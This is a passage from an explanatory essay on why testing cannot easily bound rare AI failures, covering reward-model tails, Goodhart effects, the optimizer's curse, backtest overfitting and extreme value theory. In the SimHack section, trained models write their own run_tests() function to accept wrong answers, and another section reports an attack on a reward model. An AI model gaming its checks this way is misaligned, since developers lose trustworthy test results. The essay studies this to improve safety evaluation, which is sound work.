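Kwa and colleagues don't discuss testing, but combining their theorem with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a limit on what a test can detect. Suppose a tester receives n independent outputs and has to decide whether they came from the original model or the trained one. The test's power is the probability that it correctly flags the trained model, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it wrongly flags the original. The divergence between two sets of n independent outputs is n times the divergence for one output, so Pinsker's inequality gives

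power − false-alarm rate ≤ √(n × KL/2).

With a KL divergence of 0.0001 and 1,000 outputs, the right-hand side is √0.05, or 0.22. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has at most about 27% power, no matter what the tester measures or how good the judge is.

The real power can be much lower. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy with a divergence of 0.0001 produces extreme outputs about three times in a million. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 0.3% chance of containing one, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has barely more than 5% power. The pharmacy chain's customers would receive about three such outputs a day, given its million daily uses.

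The inequality is about how easily the two policies can be told apart, and doesn't show that the rare outputs are harmful. An answer with an enormous scoring error may be nonsense that nobody would act on. But a small divergence doesn't rule out harm. If the original assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of 100,000 uses, a divergence of 0.0001 allows that rate to rise eightfold.

The limit also disappears as the divergence or the sample grows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it allows 100% power once n × KL reaches about 1.8, which takes 18,000 outputs at a divergence of 0.0001 and two at a divergence of 1. Unlike outside testers, developers can also sort the outputs from training by reward and read those with the highest scores.

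### Measured tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous. The Pythia-based model's scores for the random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed.

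These samples can't rule out a small cluster of extreme scores. By the rule of three, finding none in 16,000 texts is consistent with a cluster that has a probability of up to about 1 in 5,300. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 points, unlike the policies in the theorem. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

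Later measurements mostly agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), Li, Qian and Mou had a small Llama model complete each of two partial solutions to competition mathematics problems 5,000 times. They scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve, and nine further cases looked similar. This is good evidence about moderately high scores, but 5,000 completions provide little information about events rarer than 1 in 1,700.

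Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses scores from a toxicity classifier to give two reasons to distrust estimates of the shape parameter, which is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. First, the estimates can change with sample size. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts it was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. Second, the estimates depend on the scale of measurement. On the classifier's original scale from 0 to 1, the tails of four language models seemed heavy, with shape parameters of 0.9 to 1.2. After the scores were converted to log-odds, the shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

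The scale of the scores matters in training too, because developers maximise the average of whatever scores they use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This left the ranking of answers unchanged but made the highest scores enormous. They then trained a small language model on these scores with a KL penalty. As the trained model moved further from the original model, its training score generally kept rising, while its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

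Zhang and colleagues got steadier results by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithms of the factors by which outputs have become more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average factor, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare output affects it much more. For the three policies in the table, it rises from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7 while KL falls towards zero. They proved that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average score, for a class of heavy tails that fall faster than any power law. In their experiments, the stronger reward model's scores typically rose and levelled off. Part of this improvement may come from a stricter penalty, because they used the same β throughout and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than KL.

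Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2. They passed the model's tokens to the reward model without the prompt, which allowed meaningless text to score highly. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. The attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while those from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This setup is far from ordinary chatbot training, but it shows that optimisation can create extreme scores that a sample of ordinary answers would not contain. A light tail measured before training therefore rules out policies that reach extreme scores with almost no divergence from the original model, but a model that has diverged further could still exploit errors in the reward.

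### When the error depends on the true value

The theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that optimisation can reach extreme scores at almost no divergence holds whether or not error and true value are independent. The paper's theorems about when true value rises do assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models probably violate this assumption. The open reward models they measured seem to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that heavy optimisation reduced true performance. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the lack of independence explains this result.

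Light-tailed errors that are correct on average can still spoil the result. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in the middle range. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 1, although V itself has no upper limit. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the range need a smaller error to reach the threshold and so dominate.)

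*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependent errors more systematically. It models optimisation as keeping only outputs above a rising score threshold, and defines four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average true value as the threshold rises | Correlation between score and true value above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
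| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not specified |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not specified |

Catastrophic Goodhart with independent errors is weak in this scheme, because the average true value returns to where it started.

When V and X are jointly normal, each extra point on the threshold adds approximately

(Var V + Cov)/(Var V + Var X + 2 Cov)

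to the average true value, where Cov is the covariance of V and X. If V has a variance of 4 and X a variance of 1, this is 0.8 with no covariance, 0.71 with a covariance of 1 and 1.0 with a covariance of −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the outcome is benign whatever the covariance, but they assume that V varies more than X. Without that assumption, the formula can be negative. If V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5, each extra point lowers the average true value by 0.25. Light tails alone are therefore not enough to make optimisation safe.

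In their example of a strong outcome, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on true value, which is never negative and averages 1. Large errors occur mainly in outputs of low true value. If the tail of the error falls as 1/x², outputs scoring above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives a worse result because, in this construction, an error of a given size requires an even lower true value.

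*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that a training objective never fully captures what developers want, and that training never fully achieves the objective. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the difference between it and the proxy. That difference can grow in every direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, which makes a thin tail unlikely. The paper concludes that strong Goodhart is a plausible default, and that developers should stop early or restrict model size because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

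This argument is unconvincing where it moves from a heavy tail to a strong outcome. If errors are independent, a heavy tail gives a weak outcome, in which optimisation is wasted. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the strong outcome also depends on large errors occurring in the worst outputs. That may be true of some reward models, but someone would have to show it. Uncertainty about the tail is a reason for caution, but not for assuming the worst outcome by default.

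### How much training runs differ

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) partly tested the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point. In *SimHack*, they trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In the main version, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not show the function. A model could write its own version that accepted wrong answers. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploited the loophole.

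The researchers compared eight training recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of outputs sampled per problem. They ran each recipe ten times and used the median onset of hacking in five runs to predict the median in the other five. The predictions were wrong by 23.5% on average and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. If hacking never took over before training ended, the researchers recorded the final step as the onset, which probably explains why the error for one recipe was zero. Without that recipe, the average error was 27%.

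If the medians of five runs differ this much, a single run is weak evidence about what its training recipe usually produces. The formula for a clean record applies to training runs as well as to outputs. If ten independent runs show no hacking, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would hack is 26%. For a developer who trains only one model and finds no hacking, the bound is 95%, even after testing thousands of that model's outputs.

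Prediction was more successful with a simulator. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the median onset of hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Onset here means the point at which half of all outputs are hacks. The simulator also showed that some problem orders delayed hacking much longer than others. These results weaken the claim that the breaking point is impossible to locate, at least for a loophole that researchers already know how to detect. But predicting onset does not predict when a failure will first reach a rate of 1 in 100,000.

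### Bounded rewards and the limits of search

The theorem does not apply if developers cap the reward. Technically, every real reward model already has a cap, because a language model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to a large enough value. They also warn that a cap can distort the goal. If developers cap the profits and losses that count towards a stock-trading agent's reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

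A ceiling on the reward doesn't prevent hacking. The programming models could earn 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests, and Deng and colleagues also applied a weak KL penalty, but hacking often became the dominant behaviour. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) likewise found that selecting strongly on scores between 0 and 1 could make the chosen answers less accurate. The spread of scores near the ceiling varied widely across 500 prompts, so one measurement of a reward model's tail may not describe its behaviour on a particular prompt.

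A ceiling on the reward does change how often the hacks must occur. A model whose code compiles but fails the tests gains 3 points from each successful hack, so it has to hack a third of the time to raise its average by 1 point. A test of 20 outputs would almost certainly include a hack. Under a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can get the same gain from a few outputs in a million. A low ceiling therefore makes failures that raise the score easier to find, if the judge can recognise them, but it doesn't help with rare failures that have little effect on the score.

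Training also seems unlikely to find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others, and think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. The outputs these policies rely on may also be too rare for training to sample. The runs by Deng and colleagues produced an average of about 59,000 outputs each. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, the highest score among 59,000 outputs from the original model would typically be around 40. To gain 15 points from outputs scoring about 40 or more, a policy would have to produce them about a quarter of the time, at a divergence of about 2.3, and even a short test would reveal the change. Finding an output that scores above a million would take about 10¹⁸ samples from the original model.

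This obstacle weakens as training proceeds, because each update changes which outputs the model samples next. Outputs with moderately high scores can therefore lead the model towards outputs with higher ones. Someone who searches for high-scoring outputs directly, as in the attack on Skywork-Reward-V2, does not have to wait for the original model to produce one.

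## Choosing the best-looking of many candidates

The highest score among many candidates can mislead a developer even if the score measures exactly what the developer wants. Suppose the pharmacy chain's only aim is a high average rating from customers. It tries 20 versions of its assistant on 100 customers each. All 20 have a true average of 4.2, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so each measured average has a standard error of 0.1. The best of the 20 measured averages will typically be about 4.39. After the chain launches that version, the version's average rating will be about 4.2.

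Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the candidate with the best estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (correct on average). Selection causes this error because a candidate that was lucky in its test is more likely to be chosen.

Testing the version on another 100 customers can distinguish the optimizer's curse from a wrong proxy. If luck produced the 4.39, the new customers will rate the version at about 4.2. If the first customers gave high ratings to confident but wrong advice, the new ones will too, and the rating will stay high.

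In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the alternative with the highest true value then gets the highest estimate more often. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), it is 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. They had originally published 0.22 and 0.00 for these cases because of a simulation error.

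Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the data, and then compares the adjusted estimates. If the chain knows that true ratings vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 4.2, it should keep only 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.1²), or a fifth, of each version's difference from 4.2. The winner's 4.39 becomes 4.24. If the prior is correct, the analyst doesn't need to correct further for the number of versions tried. For rare failures, however, the adjusted estimates would depend mostly on the prior, as they did for the driverless cars.

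### One clean record among twenty

Luck can also produce a clean record. Suppose 20 assistants each have a true failure rate of 0.3%, and the chain tests each one on 1,000 uses. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean record, which is why the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is 1 − (1 − 0.0496)²⁰, or about 64%. If the true rates were just above 0.3%, and the chain launched an assistant with a clean record and reported the usual bound, that bound would be wrong in nearly two out of three searches.

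The correction starts from the chance that an assistant with failure rate p passes n tests, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). With k candidates, the chance that any assistant with a rate of p or more passes is at most k times that. Setting k × e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives

p = ln(k/0.05)/n.

For 20 candidates and 1,000 tests, this corrected upper bound is 0.6%, twice the uncorrected one. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 0.9% for 400 and 1.7% for a million. To get back to 0.3% with 20 candidates, the chain could test each candidate on about 1,000 more uses, or 20,000 in total. It could instead test only the winner on 1,000 new uses. If there are no failures in those either, the ordinary rule of three applies to them, because the chain chose the assistant before seeing the new results.

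The corrected bound holds however the candidates' results depend on one another, but it is too cautious when the candidates resemble each other. If the 20 assistants fail on exactly the same questions, they count as one candidate, and the uncorrected bound is right. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) measured this overlap when language models searched for trading strategies, and found that about a hundred strategies behaved like only six to eight independent ones. Using k = 8 instead of 100 would lower the bound for 1,000 clean tests from 0.76% to 0.51%. But Gençay measured overlap in ordinary returns, and two assistants with similar everyday answers could still have different rare faults.

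The correction is also unnecessary if the chain chose the winner for reasons unrelated to the test, such as price. It is too cautious if 19 of the assistants are so bad that they could never have passed, because only one candidate could then have had a lucky clean record. If all 20 records are clean, the uncorrected bound covers every assistant, since any assistant with a rate above 0.3% would have prevented that result at least 95% of the time. The chain would have to plan for this case in advance, because switching between bounds after seeing the results increases the chance of error.

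*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) offers alternative confidence intervals that are valid given which candidate won. When the winner is clearly ahead, these can be much narrower than intervals from a blanket correction. They work better for roughly normally distributed estimates, such as average ratings, than for a count of zero failures.

### How good the best worthless strategy looks

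Traders choose among far more than 20 candidates. A common rule is to buy a share when its recent average price crosses a longer-run average. This rule has at least five adjustable settings, and a computer can try billions of combinations on the same price history. Backtest overfitting means choosing settings that fit chance patterns in that history.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N worthless strategies will look. If a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is zero, an estimate from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y. If the N estimates are independent and normal, the highest one averages approximately

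[(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]/√y,

where Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, e is 2.718 and γ is 0.577.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues warn that anyone with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent versions is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. This overstates their result, because their formula gives the average best ratio across searches. The best of 45 versions has a ratio of at least 1 in about 44% of searches, and raising that to 95% takes about 235 versions.

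In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the effect on unpredictable simulated prices. Their program bought or sold one stock on a fixed day each month, and searched for the best day, holding period and stop-loss limit. In 400 runs, the winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in the data used for the search and on zero in new data. Half of the runs tried 55,000 combinations on ten years of prices. The formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 for 55,000 independent strategies, so the overlapping combinations were probably equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

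The number of trials can also be larger than a researcher realises. In *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, Novy-Marx (2015) combined random signals that had no power to predict real stock returns. Picking the best k of n signals and combining them biased the backtest almost as much as picking the single best of nᵏ. A backtest that combines the best three of ten signals is therefore almost as biased as one that uses the best of 1,000. Its t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) would have to be almost 4, instead of the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

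### Measuring backtest overfitting

Holding out part of the data does not solve this if the researcher can try again, because someone who tests enough strategies will find one that does well on both parts by luck. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) therefore proposes a measure that uses the results of every strategy tried.

Bailey and colleagues estimate the probability of backtest overfitting with a procedure they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. The analyst cuts the record of profits and losses into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, finds the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in half of the blocks, and checks its rank among all the strategies in the other half. The analyst repeats this for every possible choice of half the blocks, which makes 12,870 splits for 16 blocks. (The paper gives 12,780, apparently a slip.)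 The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the selected strategy ranks below the median in the other half.

If every strategy is equally worthless, a winner's rank in the other half is a matter of chance, so the measure averages about 50%. In one of the paper's examples, it was 74%. The winners in that example had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the half used to choose them, but about 78% had negative ratios in the other half. For a real investment strategy, the measure was about 4%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%.

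The measure compares ranks, so a winner can pass and still lose money if the other candidates lose more. It also depends on researchers reporting every strategy they tried. Like the bootstrap, it cannot reveal a rare loss that appears nowhere in the record.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, took another approach and turned the expected best score into a hurdle. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula as

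DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1)/√(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)],

where SR is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The skewness of the returns is g₃, and g₄ is their kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 3 for a normal distribution. SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies.

Suppose a researcher tries 45 strategies on five years of daily data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If the returns are normal, the hurdle is 1.0 a year and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.87, below the usual standard of 0.95. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.999. With 45 trials, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30 lower the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.87 to 0.83. This adjustment is small, and it uses only the skewness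 visible in the sample.

The standard of 0.95 is stricter than it appears. The best of 45 independent worthless strategies would reach 1.5 in only about 2% of searches, yet a score of 1.5 fails the standard here. The formula assumes that the winner's score varies around the hurdle as much as a single strategy's score varies around its true value, but the highest of 45 scores varies much less. A failure therefore doesn't show that luck is the more likely explanation.

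Some real searches fall well short of any reasonable standard. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* counted 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which put the hurdle for one strategy at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.2 annualised. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423. A deflated Sharpe ratio below 0.5 means the winner scored less than the best of that many worthless rules would be expected to score.

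Practitioners often halve a backtested Sharpe ratio. A digest from the CFA Institute (2016) describes a method that discounts low ratios more than high ones. One way to do this is to multiply the best-looking strategy's p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the strategy is worthless) by the number of trials, then convert the result back into a Sharpe ratio. With 45 trials and five years of data, this reduces a ratio from 2 to 1.6, or from 1.2 to 0.44.

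All these corrections need an accurate count of trials. The software in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) sends every strategy a language model proposes through one evaluation point, which records it. Gençay went further and built the hurdle into the search, which could accept only strategies that cleared it. This created a new weakness, because adding mediocre strategies lowers the hurdle. The hurdle rises with both the number of trials and the variation in their scores, and mediocre strategies reduce the variation by more than enough to offset the higher count. If a search has 50 trials and adds another 50 that all score exactly the average, its hurdle falls by about 22%. Gençay's remedies are to set a minimum for the variation or to prevent the hurdle from falling.

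With the hurdle, 36 of Gençay's 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. In every group of searches, the confidence interval for the selected strategies' later Sharpe ratio included zero, so the hurdle mainly changed what the searches reported.

### Backtests compared with later results

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on the Quantopian platform, each with at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance.

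Noise alone could explain most of the weakness of the correlation. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, five years of backtests could explain only about 6% of the variation in six months of later results, even without any selection. The link between the number of backtests and the size of the gap is better evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later results would not produce it.

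A 2017 study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez examined 215 strategies that investment banks sold to clients, as summarised in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%, and the fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. That difference is consistent with overfitting, because complex strategies have more settings to adjust, although changing markets may have contributed to the overall decline. The study measured ordinary performance, not how often a strategy with a good backtest later suffers a rare, severe loss.

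### Test, fix, retest

Software developers usually search by repairing one system instead of choosing among many. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes a failure in 1 of 100,000 uses, so its total failure rate is 1%. A test of 1,000 uses finds about ten failures, probably from ten different faults. The developers repair all ten faults perfectly and run the same 1,000 uses again. This time there are no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, but the true rate has fallen only to 0.99%. A test on 1,000 new uses would find about ten more failures, and the chance of it finding none is about 1 in 21,000.

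If a single fault had caused all ten failures, the same repairs would have removed the whole 1%, and the second run would have looked identical. The second run can confirm that the repairs work on the known cases, but the number of separate causes among the original failures is better evidence of what remains.

Developers cannot validly apply the rule of three to all failures other than those they found and repaired. They defined this category after seeing the results, so any test would contain no failures in it. If they had decided beforehand to count dangerous doses separately and found none, the 0.3% bound on dangerous doses would be valid for the original version. It would carry over to the repaired version only if the repairs did not affect advice on doses.

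*The Dangers of Backtesting*, a textbook chapter on trading strategies, describes how repeatedly adjusting a strategy after testing it turns the test data into training data. It recommends using backtests to discard bad strategies, never to improve them. That rule is difficult to follow for a company whose test has just shown its assistant recommending overdoses. The company can fix the fault, as long as it doesn't use the old test as evidence about the repaired version's overall failure rate.

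How much reuse weakens a test set depends on what the developers learn from it. Suppose someone else runs the test and tells them only whether a version passed every case. They submit up to ten versions and stop at the first that passes. Since every earlier answer was "failed", they could have written down the whole sequence of versions in advance, so the correction for ten candidates applies. The bound is ln(10/0.05)/1000, or 0.53%. If they see which cases failed, they can write the next version to suit those cases, and the correction is no longer valid.

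New test cases for each round remove this problem, but developers who keep testing until a version passes still have many chances to pass by luck. They can allow for this without knowing the number of rounds in advance by accepting a 2.5% chance of error in the first round and halving it in each later round, which keeps the total below 5%. With 1,000 new cases per round and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.37% in the first round and 0.65% in the fifth.

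Other methods let developers reuse a test set by limiting what they learn from it. Gençay cites the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. It compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-back data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-back data. Otherwise it returns the held-back score with random noise added. The Ladder, designed for competitions, reports a new, rounded score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

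Both methods suit average accuracy better than rare failures. In a test of 1,000 uses, one dangerous dose changes the failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A margin or noise level of one percentage point, which might be reasonable for accuracy, would hide that change.

### Evidence from image benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years, apparently with less harm than this theory would suggest. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and the better models generally led by more on the new images than on the old ones. If researchers had mainly been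 fitting their models to the old test images, the latest models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

This is good evidence that reuse can do little damage to comparisons of average accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 500 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and its score has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, so chance can change the ranking only slightly. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases would probably not appear in those images, so two models could keep their places in the ranking even if one had a far higher rate of such failures. A safety claim also depends on the failure rate itself, not just the ranking, and the accuracy scores did change between the old and new images.

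### Optimising a rare risk while estimating it

Selecting on average performance can favour the candidates with the worst tails. Suppose ten strategies gain 0.5 on every use, and ten others are copies of the earlier losing strategy, which usually gains 1 but very occasionally loses 20,000. After 1,000 uses of each, a losing strategy will almost certainly have the best average. Selecting on measured tail risk will not reliably help, because most of the losing strategies will not yet have had a loss.

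Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, study how to pick the candidate with the least tail risk from simulations. They find that direct estimates of extreme risk are unreliable because so few samples fall in the tail, so they compare how quickly each candidate's tail falls, which they can estimate from less extreme losses. If the losses follow approximate power laws, this comparison identifies the right candidate at sufficiently extreme levels. The method would not expose the losing strategy, because that strategy has no moderate losses from which to estimate the tail.

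The difficulty grows when a developer adjusts a system continuously instead of choosing from a list. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, consider a decision x that minimises

F(x) = f(x) + γp(x),

where f(x) is the average loss, p(x) measures the extreme risk, and γ is the weight on that risk. For the two terms to balance, γ has to be roughly 1/p at the best decision. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, a small error in p(x) therefore has a large effect on the total.

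Ordinary sampling would need far too many trials to estimate p(x) at every step. A simulation can reduce the number by making the rare event more frequent and correcting for the change. But this works well only if the analyst tunes the simulation to the decision under study, and bad tuning can make it worse than ordinary sampling. Lam and Meesena use the term "curse of circularity" for this problem, because the analyst needs a good estimate of the risk to find the best decision but needs to know that decision to get a good estimate.

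Earlier researchers retuned the simulation at each step as if the current decision were the best one. In the long run, the estimates are as precise as if the analyst had known the best decision from the start. Lam and Meesena show that this method can still take an impractical number of steps, because the risk changes sharply from one decision to the next.

They illustrate this by searching for the value that a standard normal variable Z exceeds once in 100,000 times. The search minimises x + 100,000 × E[max(Z − x, 0)], and the answer is about 4.26. The slope is about −50,000 at x = 0 and almost exactly 1 at x = 10. Each step subtracts the slope times a chosen step size from x. With a step size of 0.0001, a search starting at 0 jumps to about 5, then moves back by less than 0.0001 at a time and needs more than 6,000 steps to get within 0.1 of the answer. In Lam and Meesena's own example,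 a similar search overshot to about 5.4, a smaller step size made progress slow, and larger ones sent the search far from the answer.

Their remedy is to start from a decision whose extreme risk is already low, which in the example means any x at or above the answer. From there, searches that also used a tuned simulation converged reliably with a suitable step size. Even with such a start, ordinary sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be as stable.

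The theory covers light-tailed risks, and the developer must know a safe decision before the search begins. Lam and Meesena note that a very conservative decision can usually avoid the rare event almost entirely. The pharmacy chain could first refer every question about doses to a pharmacist, then let the assistant answer a few kinds of question at a time. Unlike Lam and Meesena, the chain has no simulation that makes dangerous doses more frequent, so a short test could not show whether each change was safe.

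## Extrapolating from observed cases to rarer ones

A short test may contain no severe failures but several near misses. Extreme value theory uses the largest observations in a sample to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. Hydrologists use it to plan for floods worse than any on record, and researchers have recently applied it to rare behaviour in language models. The method can estimate much lower probabilities than the rule of three can bound, but only by assuming that rarer cases follow the same pattern as the observed ones.

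### Block maxima and exceedances

An engineer with 50 years of daily rainfall records might keep only each year's highest daily total. These 50 values are block maxima, the largest observations in blocks of equal length. If the distribution of the maxima, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a limit as the blocks get longer, that limit must be one of three types, and a shape parameter, ξ, determines which.

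| Type | Shape ξ | Tail of the original data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Negative | Ends at a finite maximum | Uniform |
| Gumbel | Zero | Falls faster than any power law | Normal, exponential, lognormal |
| Fréchet | Positive | Falls roughly as a power law | Pareto, Student-t |

A shape of zero doesn't guarantee a light tail, because the lognormal distribution falls more slowly than any exponential.

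Keeping one value a year wastes data, since a wet year may have several days worse than the worst day of a dry one. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and study every observation above it. If y is the amount by which an observation exceeds the threshold, then for high thresholds

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ is in the same units as the data, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the table. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The chance that an exceedance is larger than 10σ is 1 in 22,000 if ξ is zero, 1 in 243 if ξ is 0.2 and 1 in 36 if ξ is 0.5. If ξ is −0.2, no exceedance can be larger than 5σ. For a tail that falls as x^−α, ξ is 1/α, so the US stocks with an average tail index of 3.31 have a ξ of about 0.3.

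Extrapolating with this formula depends on three premises. The sample must contain enough exceedances to estimate σ and ξ. The distribution must stay the same throughout data collection and the forecast period. The tail must have a regular form, so that the pattern just above the threshold continues to the level of interest. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that most well-known distributions have such a tail. But they point out that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee about those regions needs an extra assumption.

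### How far the estimates spread

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 outputs for severity, 50 of them exceed the threshold, and the estimated shape parameter ξ is 0.2. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* gives the standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of exceedances. Here that is 1.2/√50, or about 0.17. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), the large-sample variance behind this formula is the same whether the analyst fixes the threshold in advance or sets it at one of the observations.

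The level that an output exceeds with probability p is

u + (σ/ξ)[(0.05/p)^ξ − 1],

where 0.05 is the share of outputs above the threshold. The table gives this level in units of σ above the threshold, for the estimated shape and for one standard error either side of it.

| Exceeded once in | ξ = 0.03 | ξ = 0.20 | ξ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs | 4.2 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 outputs | 6.8 | 12 | 24 |
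| 100,000 outputs | 9.7 | 22 | 60 |
| 1 million outputs | 13 | 39 | 145 |

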